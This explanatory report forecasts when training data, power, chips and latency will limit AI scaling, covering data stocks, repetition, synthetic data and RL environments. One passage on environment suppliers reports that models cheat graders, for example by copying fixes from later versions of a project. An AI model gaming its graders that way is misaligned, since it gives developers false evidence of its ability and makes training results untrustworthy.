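Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. These central values give 440 trillion tokens. All three are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that covers the full ranges gives a median of 510 trillion tokens.

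| Source | Tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion | |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | |

The figure for the whole web comes from a different method, which multiplies the number of internet users by the amount of text each one uploads.

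Much of this text is spam, duplicates or fragments. The team concluded from experiments with filters that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates. They adjusted the stock upward because training on the same text more than once can be useful. With middle values of 20% for the usable share and 3 for the repetition multiplier, the usable stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives the same figure, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Because the 300 trillion includes repetition, it corresponds to only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

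The stock grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as fast as new ones appear. The team settled on an estimate of 0% to 10% growth a year.

### When training runs will need all of it

The team's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave much earlier dates. It predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. The central estimate for high-quality text was 2024, based on an assumed stock of about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

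Two findings delayed that date by four years, to 2028, because they changed how much existing text counted as usable. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Experiments with repeated text then raised it by another factor of two to five.

For the demand side, the 2024 revision averages two projections. One extends the past growth of training datasets, which was 2.4-fold a year. The largest datasets then had around 10 trillion tokens, so they would reach 300 trillion after ln 30 / ln 2.4 = 3.9 years, in 2028. The other derives the size of the dataset from training compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND becomes

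D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 400 trillion tokens. Combining the projections gives an 80% chance that the largest run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

Developers would use up the available text sooner if they kept training on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. At five times that ratio, the projected date moves to 2027, and at a hundred times it moves to 2025.

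Published dataset sizes have grown more slowly than the trend. If they had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from mid-2024, the largest would have passed 80 trillion tokens by late 2026. In 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 on 33 trillion in 2026. The leading American developers rarely publish dataset sizes, so theirs could be larger.

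The compute projection has been more accurate. For Grok 4, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, the formula gives 41 trillion tokens, close to the largest published datasets. The true figure is probably lower, because some of a reasoning model's compute goes to training that uses no web text. A run that used the whole stock of text would need a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that run comes in mid-2028. At 3.6-fold growth, the rate expected once runs stop getting longer, it comes in early 2029, and at 2.5-fold growth, the rate for world chip sales, it comes in mid-2030. A shortage of chips or power would therefore delay the point when text runs out.

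### Why sparse models need more text

These dates assume 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio is right for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most frontier developers whose designs are public now build sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated how much text these models need.

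The calculation starts from the report on Llama 3, a dense model, for which Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter to be best. A 2025 study of sparse models found that a model using one thirty-second of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. That makes 40 × 6 = 240 tokens for each active parameter. Writing N for the active parameters,

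D = 240N, so N = D/240

C = 6ND = 6D²/240 = D²/40

D = √(40C)

Nesov expected the Abilene site to make a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP possible in 2026. Such a run would use D = √(1.6 × 10²⁹) = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 400 trillion, to train a model with about 1.7 trillion active parameters. More generally, a run of C FLOP with r tokens per active parameter uses D = √(rC/6) tokens.

| Training compute | Share of parameters active | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed |
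|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 in 8 | 120 | 280 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 in 32 | 240 | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 in 32 | 240 | 1,400 trillion |

By this calculation, a single run on 2026 hardware could need more than the usable stock. Five passes over a 40-trillion-token dataset would supply only half of the 400 trillion tokens. For the largest run in the table, a developer would have to assemble 100 trillion distinct tokens and make fourteen passes over them.

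DeepSeek-V4-Pro offers a rough check on Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, since about one in 33 of its parameters is active. It trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, almost three times as many. DeepSeek may have used extra text to make the model cheaper to run, so this doesn't confirm that 240 is the best ratio.

The calculation gives the amount of text that makes the best use of the compute, but a developer can train on less and get a model that is only modestly worse. In the Chinchilla formula with corrected constants, halving the text and doubling the parameters raises the loss by as much as losing 16% of the compute. Using a quarter of the text and four times the parameters is equivalent to losing about half the compute. These figures are for dense models, and nobody has shown that they hold for sparse ones. If they do, a developer whose compute calls for 400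 trillion tokens would lose little by having only 200 trillion, but a great deal by having only 40 trillion.

### Reading the same text again

Developers once avoided repeating text because they feared that models would memorise it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated text. They found that training for up to about four epochs, or complete passes through the text, worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, adding little beyond about fifteen. Mixing in computer code increased the supply by another factor of two.

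Later studies seemed to conflict with this, and some found that larger models suffered more from repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explained much of the disagreement by measuring the value of a repeated token directly. Suppose a model reads U distinct tokens several times, for a total of D tokens, and ends up with the same loss as a model that read U_eq fresh tokens once. The value of a repeated token is then

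η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

η is 1 if repeated tokens are as useful as fresh ones, and 0 if they are worthless. If a model that reads a billion tokens four times matches one that reads 3.4 billion fresh tokens, the 3 billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

In their experiments, tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeats fell to one half after a number of passes given by

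R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That is about five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, slightly more than they measured, and ten at Nesov's ratio of 240. Ten passes through 40 trillion tokens would supply Nesov's 400 trillion. With each repeated token counted as half a fresh one, they would have the effect of about 40 + 0.5 × 360 = 220 trillion fresh tokens.

Larger models tolerate less repetition if the amount of text stays fixed. When every model had the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. It hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. A developer that has run out of new text has a fixed amount to train on. By the formula, a model ten times larger than Nesov's, trained on the same 40 trillion tokens, would reach the halfway point after five passes.

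Repeating each portion of the text several times before moving on to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats across the whole training run.

The main experiments used dense models with up to 361 million parameters and at most about 110 billion training tokens, so applying the formula to trillions of tokens is a long extrapolation. One of Nesov's readers suspected that huge datasets already contain many explanations of the same ideas, in which case repeating the data would lose its value sooner. Chai and Xiong's datasets are too small to test this.

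### Using more compute on a fixed stock

A developer that has run out of text can still enlarge the model. Epoch AI estimated that this could be worth up to a further 100-fold increase in ordinary scaling before progress levelled off. The corrected Chinchilla constants imply a somewhat lower limit. Starting from a well-balanced model, using ten times the compute to add parameters alone is worth about as much as a 6-fold increase in compute balanced between parameters and data. A 100-fold increase used this way is worth a 19-fold balanced increase, and an infinitely large model would be worth only a 56-fold one. A text shortage would therefore appear as falling returns on compute long before it stopped progress.

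Even this may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that a bigger model never does worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by training models on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, extra passes and parameters eventually made the models worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The paper points out that Muennighoff's formula can't describe such results, and that Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which repetition did harm.

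Stronger weight decay solved the problem. This setting shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step, which discourages memorisation, and the largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. Loss then kept falling as models grew, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The second term is the limit for an infinitely large model trained this way. The team got below it by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method known as ensembling. With 300 million parameters per model and better settings, the limit fell to 3.27.

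The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss reached by combining ensembles with larger models. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but the team distilled an ensemble of eight into a single small model and kept 83% of the benefit. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with 73 billion.

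The method needs an enormous amount of compute. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters. The team's largest single model had 140 times as many and was trained on the text eight times over, so it took 1,120 times the compute of a balanced single pass. A developer that had used all its text in a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP couldn't come close to increasing its compute 1,120-fold. Smaller versions of the method would use less compute and may suit fields such as medicine, where text is scarcer than compute.

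The team's projections suggest that the saving persists with larger datasets, but a frontier dataset is about 200,000 times the size of 200 million tokens. If a 5.17-fold saving held at that scale, it would delay the shortage by ln 5.17 / ln 2.4 = 1.9 years, assuming datasets kept growing at their past rate of 2.4 times a year.

### Filters, images and private messages

Filtering shrinks the stock of text, but it can make the rest more useful. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the strongest model was trained on only the best tenth of the original web text, and adding the rest gave no benefit over repeating that tenth. They still expected little gain from better selection. One method they reviewed helped about as much as enlarging the dataset by 20%, and another helped less than tripling the dataset would.

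Looser filters might do more for a large training run. Mohri and Duchi found that filters become less useful as compute grows. If large models can learn from 40% of the web's text instead of 20%, the usable stock doubles, which is enough for about ten months of dataset growth.

Images and video add 1,650 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion of raw web text. Even if they were as useful as text, which is doubtful, they would postpone the shortage by only about 20 months. The total depends on the assumption that one image or one second of video equals 30 text tokens. A finer encoding would produce more tokens from the same video without adding information. Mixing images with text has helped models in some experiments, but one reply to Nesov cites LeCun's argument that current methods suit video poorly because a whole frame is far harder to predict than the next token.

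Social media platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the point when training data runs out by about a year and a half. But the text belongs to rival companies, much of it is low quality, and training on private messages would seriously violate the writers' privacy.

Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They dismissed this as uneconomical for general text.

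### Text written by models

By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is comparable to all the high-quality text in Common Crawl. If this synthetic text were as useful for training as human writing, it would end the shortage of training data.

Experiments on training with synthetic text have given mixed results. When researchers trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, the text became more uniform and less realistic. Part of the reason is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a million. A model that mentions it at exactly that rate still has a 37% chance of leaving it out of a million documents, and the next model then can't learn it. Repeating this process tends to remove rare facts while preserving common ones. Other studies found that models improved more slowly with scale when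 they trained on synthetic text.

Keeping the original human text in the training data reduces the damage, because the original text still contains the rare facts. More varied synthetic text also helps. The experiments are therefore evidence against replacing human text with synthetic text, but they are less informative about adding synthetic text to human text.

The clearest gains from synthetic data have come where a program can check the output. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the winner determined by the rules. DeepMind also trained AlphaGeometry entirely on synthetic geometry problems and their proofs. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

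### Tasks and environments for practice

Developers now pay for data designed around such checks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The developer has to supply the task, the grader and an environment, which is the software the model works in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program.

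Coding tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public benchmark, makes them from 450,000 proposed changes to about 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Filters keep changes that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project. A task is valid only if some test fails before the programmer's fix, every such test passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing else. This process yields 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Developers can make more by having a model insert bugs into working code and checking that a test then fails.

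Most other work has no public archive of problems with tests attached. Engineers have to copy the software, and accountants, doctors or lawyers have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI. Their findings and Kourabi and Patel's show roughly what prices were in early 2026.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
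| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |

A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. They argued that cheap tasks would waste this compute, and predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. The $15 figure was what customers paid for Grok 4's output, which may be well above the cost of running the chips. Several months later, most of the prices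 Barber and Denain heard were still below the prediction.

By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Larger firms such as Surge, Mercor and Turing recruit experts and manage their work. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers. Both also build their own environments.

Mercor's revenue gives some idea of how fast the supply is growing. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. In July its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said annualised revenue was above $2 billion, twice the level of four months earlier (中财网,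 *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍*, 2026). The company told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which would slow its growth to about twofold a year. Revenue also rises when prices do, so the number of tasks may have grown more slowly than revenue.

In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million in new funding and had a network of more than five million experts. Mercor had also bought Deeptune, whose team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Even so, Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each involving work that nobody has yet tested models on.

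Money is unlikely to limit this input soon. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each. OpenAI projected spending about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a training-data budget of only $500 million for that year and says OpenAI expected to spend less later. This expected decline seems to conflict with suppliers' rapid growth, unless OpenAI planned to do more of the work itself.

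The people Barber and Denain interviewed had more trouble with quality. Experts are fairly easy to find, but suppliers have to make sure those experts don't ask a chatbot to write the tasks. Suppliers also have to fix their graders repeatedly because models find ways to cheat. In some coding tasks, for example, a model could look up later versions of the project and copy the fix. Suppliers can hire more experts within weeks, but building teams that can catch these problems takes longer.

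### Turning compute into data

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI, because people had built up the supply over many years and there is only one internet. He concluded that pretraining, the stage in which models learn from huge collections of text, would end in its current form. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that compute grows exponentially while web text grows only linearly, so data will be the limit in the long run.

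The comparison with fuel is only partly right, because text remains available after a model has trained on it. But developers can gain only once from expanding their training data from a small part of the web to nearly all of it, just as a country can burn its coal only once. The 2025 paper also treats compute as effectively unlimited, although money, chips and power limit it.

Others expect developers to use compute to make new data. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts. If it tries 64 times, it has a 96% chance of at least one success. A reliable checker can pick out that success, and the model can then train on a solution it rarely produced before. The programmer Will Brown explained in a talk that AI Engineer summarised that developers don't have to supply the answers if they can assess the ones the model produces.

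A model learns from repeated attempts at a problem only if it solves the problem on some attempts and fails on others. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and some stop using a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks as their models improve.

Kourabi and Patel offer the best evidence that such training can replace growth in text. They report that for 18 months OpenAI built its main models, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so the gains came from later training. Nesov thought it very likely that o3 started from a newer model, which would weaken the case. He also cited a 2025 experiment in which models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when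 allowed up to several hundred attempts. That suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, though the runs were short and the experiment doesn't show how much larger ones would add.

The conversion works best where checking is easy and hard to fool, as in mathematics, games and code with good tests. It also works for office software when a program can confirm the result, such as a figure in a spreadsheet. It is weaker where tests capture only part of what matters. For example, some programs are much easier to maintain than others that pass the same tests. For legal advice or a business presentation, experts write a list of criteria and another model applies it, so the quality of the data depends on the experts and the grader. Success in one field also may not help much in others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer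 less well to other abilities.

Sutton doubts that simulations can supply enough training data. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They want models to keep learning from their own experience. Villalobos and colleagues also expected models to need real-world experience at some point to learn things that people don't know. Such data would arrive more slowly than test results from a coding task. If a chemistry experiment takes a week, more chips can't shorten it, so a developer that wants more results needs more laboratories.

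## Comparing the limits to find which input binds first

Forecasts of chips, electricity and text use different units, so comparing them directly doesn't show which will run short first. Forecasters therefore convert each one into the largest training run that the input would allow in a given year, in FLOP. The lowest figure is the largest run that anyone could carry out, and the input behind it is the binding one:

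largest possible run = min(power limit, chip limit, data limit, latency limit)

Latency is the delay that remains in each step of training however many chips share the work.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI applied this method in its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. It estimated that American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of power capacity and would have roughly 90 by 2030. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. It assumed that the largest company would control 33% of those 30 gigawatts and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 0.33 × 0.8 × 30, or about 8 gigawatts.

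An H100 chip and its supporting equipment draw 1,700 watts, and the chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If chips do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a six-month run (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40% utilisation could use

8 × 10⁹ × (4 × 2 × 10¹⁵ / 1,700) × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its middle case, one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

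The rule C = 6ND converts the data limit into a compute limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, it becomes C = 0.3D². Epoch AI estimated that text, images and video would supply between 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion usable tokens. Because compute grows with the square of D, this fifty-fold range in tokens corresponds to a more than 2,500-fold range in compute.

| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run in FLOP (80% interval) |
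|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Data links between sites | 4 to 20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

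Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Epoch expected power to bind first, followed by chips.

### Latency and data movement

Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps can't overlap. Within a step, the text has to pass through the network's layers in order. Extra chips speed up the arithmetic, but the developer still has to wait for each operation to start and for the chips to exchange results.

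Epoch AI calculated the shortest possible wait on existing hardware. Starting a matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from chips in the same server takes another 9.2. A transformer layer needs four multiplications in a row, on both the forward and the backward pass, so each layer adds at least 8 × 13.7 = 110 microseconds to every step. The shortest possible run then lasts

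T = t × L × D/B

where t is the wait per layer, L is the number of layers, and D/B is the number of steps, the training tokens divided by the batch size. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, 20 tokens per parameter and a number of layers that grows slowly with the size of the model. With a wait of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters and needs 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

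Limited memory speed makes waits longer in very large clusters. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before using it, and an H100 can perform about 670 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit parameter. Each token needs only two operations per parameter, so the chip stays busy only if it applies each parameter to about 330 tokens at a time. A batch of 60 million tokens contains about 180,000 groups of that size. A cluster of 300 million chips would therefore have to assign about 1,650 chips to each group and split single multiplications among them. Those chips would sit in many servers, and exchanging results between servers would raise the wait to about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

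Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a critical size, adding text to a batch barely improves the update. Epoch AI's range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² assumes that this critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. That assumption is a conjecture. Developers could also connect chips more directly or build models with fewer layers.

Under the assumptions with a fixed batch size, the largest run is proportional to (T × B/t)^1.57, so halving the wait would triple it. Shorter runs also have a lower latency limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a successor to the study, cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. A run of that length would have a latency limit of about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the nine-month figure. The power and chip limits would fall only by a factor of 4.5, so for short runs the latency limit is closer to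 them than the table suggests.

Training across several sites adds another exchange of data at each step. Suppose that one network switch, carrying 51.2 terabits per second, connects each pair of neighbouring sites. For a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, sending the updates out and back takes

2 × 16 × 10¹² × 8 / (51.2 × 10¹²) = 5 seconds

Light needs another 0.1 seconds to travel around a network that spans the United States. In 300 days, the sites could complete about 5 million steps and process 300 trillion tokens, for a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected sites to use 8 to 32 switches per connection by 2030, each several times faster, which raises the limit well above the power limit.

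### The chance that every input suffices

A forecaster can't conclude that a run is probably feasible just because each input will probably suffice, since the run needs all of them. Suppose power, chips, data and latency each have an 80% chance of allowing a certain run. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them allow it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For an 80% chance overall, each input would need a 95% chance.

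Limits are rarely independent, and a positive correlation between them raises the joint chance. The figures below assume bell-shaped uncertainty and the same correlation between every pair of limits.

| Correlation between limits | Chance that all four allow the run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 66% |
| 1 | 80% |

If shortages tended to occur at different times, the joint chance would be below 41%, and possibly as low as 20%. Positive correlation makes fixing a single shortage less helpful, because when one input falls short, the others probably do too.

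Epoch AI used simulation to account for correlation. In each of many runs, it drew values for all the uncertain quantities together, calculated the limits, and kept the lowest. It set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that investors who pay for one will also pay for the other. It also assumed that developers would train for longer if chips or power were scarce.

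The published intervals give rough odds for each limit. If each interval represents a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, power has a 50% chance of allowing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, chips 80% and data 82%, while latency is almost certain to allow it. The chance that all four do is 32% if the limits are independent, and 37% if power and chips have a correlation of 0.5. Both figures are lower than Epoch AI's "likely" suggests. However, the true chance may be higher because Epoch AI estimated supply cautiously, leaving out synthetic data and any power plants beyond those already forecast.

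The reconstruction also shows how uncertain the ranking is. The power limit is below the chip limit in about 70% of cases. The data limit has such a wide range that it falls below the power limit in 22% of cases, even though the middle of its range is 17 times higher.

### Checking the estimate against later evidence

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that the largest runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP and draw around 10 gigawatts by 2030. That is half the 2024 study's compute figure, a difference of less than six months at growth of 4- to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI no longer named power as the first limit. It found no clear obstacle in power, chips, data or latency, and considered investment the main uncertainty.

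Its figures still imply a slowdown around the end of the decade. A frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was in progress. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow 4- to 5-fold a year and installed computing power 2.3-fold, so this share would have to rise quickly. At 4.5-fold growth, it would reach the 26% that the 2024 study allowed for one run after

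ln(0.26/0.025) / ln(4.5/2.3) = 3.5 years

or around 2029. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, unless runs became longer.

The assumption of 26% may be too high. Epoch AI based it on Google's entire stock of chips in early 2024. A later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI put all of OpenAI's compute, including what it used to serve users, at 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If a developer had 12.5% of the supply and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would use 10% of the world's supply. The middle estimate for power would then fall from 2 × 10²⁹ to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the chip limit would fall by the same factor. However, the leading developers' shares are growing, so one of them could reach 26% by 2030.

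Training runs have so far grown about as fast as the study projected. It started from runs of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and assumed fourfold yearly growth, which gives about 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Our World in Data estimates that its training used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model. Because Grok 4 was already well ahead of the trend in mid-2025, the record less than doubled over the next year or so.

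The largest training run would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach the higher projection of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, or threefold a year to reach the lower one of 10²⁹. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as world chip sales, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁸.

These comparisons may leave out the largest training run, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the figures also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Part of the projected growth to 2030 comes from the move to 8-bit arithmetic, which adds operations without making each one more useful.

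The largest known training runs also use much less compute than the hardware would allow. The monthly capacity given in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) works out at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three months at that site would have been enough for a run more than twice the size of Grok 4's. By late 2026, Colossus 2 could have performed four times GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 100 days. Developers also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the size of the largest run in a given year depends partly on their priorities.

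### What is feasible and what investors will fund

The 2024 study estimated what developers could build if they had the money, but didn't predict whether they would get it. It put the hardware cost of a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. We can therefore add money to the comparison as a fifth limit. At that price, a developer that could raise only $50 billion would be limited to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, well below the middle estimate for power.

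More money would also raise some of the other limits. The power limit is based on the growth that utilities and analysts forecast in 2024, which a determined buyer could exceed. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of H100 chips. By 2030 the added cost would rise to 40%, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power while the electricity needed for each operation would fall only fourfold. Epoch AI thought suppliers could add as much as 100 gigawatts if they planned three to five years ahead.

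Chip production is harder to expand than power supply because it depends on a few companies with specialised factories and workers, so chips would probably become the binding input if investors paid for enough power plants. Epoch AI estimated that even if TSMC used all its advanced production for AI chips until 2030, the limit would be between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Compute can also relieve a shortage of data. Suppose that a developer uses an existing model to write the training text for a new one that needs ten times as much training compute. The new model has √10 times as many parameters as the old one's N. Training it takes 6 × √10 × N FLOP per token. Having the old model reason step by step takes about ten times its usual 2N FLOP per token, so generating the text costs

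(10 × 2N) / (6 × √10 × N) ≈ 1.05

times as much as training on it. The total compute roughly doubles. If this worked for all kinds of text, the data limit would disappear, and the largest run on a given set of chips would be half as large. Nobody had shown that it worked at the scale of frontier pretraining when Epoch AI made the calculation.

Whether investors will provide $200 billion depends on what they expect AI to earn. Epoch AI pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a small part of their work might justify the cost. Epoch's *AI in 2030* noted that the leading developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. But one developer would need the $200 billion for a single cluster, and that is more than a fifth of what SemiAnalysis now expects the world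 to spend on AI accelerators in 2030.

### Why published answers differ

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data, though they considered continued investment a major uncertainty. Over five years, 125-fold growth is 2.6-fold a year, about half the past rate, so their conclusion is compatible with a considerable slowdown. They also calculate that fivefold yearly growth would multiply compute by 3,000. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, far above the middle estimates for power and chips in the 2024 study.

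Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list several possible obstacles to AI advancing from human level to superintelligence, but they don't rank them and consider the importance of each an open question. They think current growth might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030. They expect high-quality text to run out later this decade, and other possible obstacles they list include money, chips and energy. They also say that slow memory and slow connections between chips could waste much of the compute that developers buy.

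| Source | First input to run short | When | What it measures | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power, then chips | Around 2030 | One run | Taken as given |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Human-written text | 2026 to 2032 | One run | Past growth continues |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | None clearly; investment is uncertain | Not before 2030 | One run | Main uncertainty |
| Nesov, 2025 | Money | After 2028 | One training system | Stops growing |
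| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | None clearly; investment is uncertain | Not before 2030 | Largest models | Major uncertainty |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Text, with no overall ranking | Later this decade | AI progress in general | Open question |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Power | Already in 2026 | All planned data centres | Companies' current plans |

The sources disagree partly because they cover different periods. Goldman Sachs describes delays to data centres that companies want to open now, while Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible in 2030. A shortage of turbines could hold up many projects this year and ease before 2030. Genewein and colleagues look further ahead, so they include obstacles that might not matter for another decade.

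The input that binds first can also depend on whether the forecast is for the largest training run or for the world's total AI computing capacity. The compute used in the largest run can grow faster than total capacity if runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips. A power shortage could therefore delay half of all planned data centres while the largest developer still had enough electricity for a record run. This becomes less likely as that developer's share of the chips grows.

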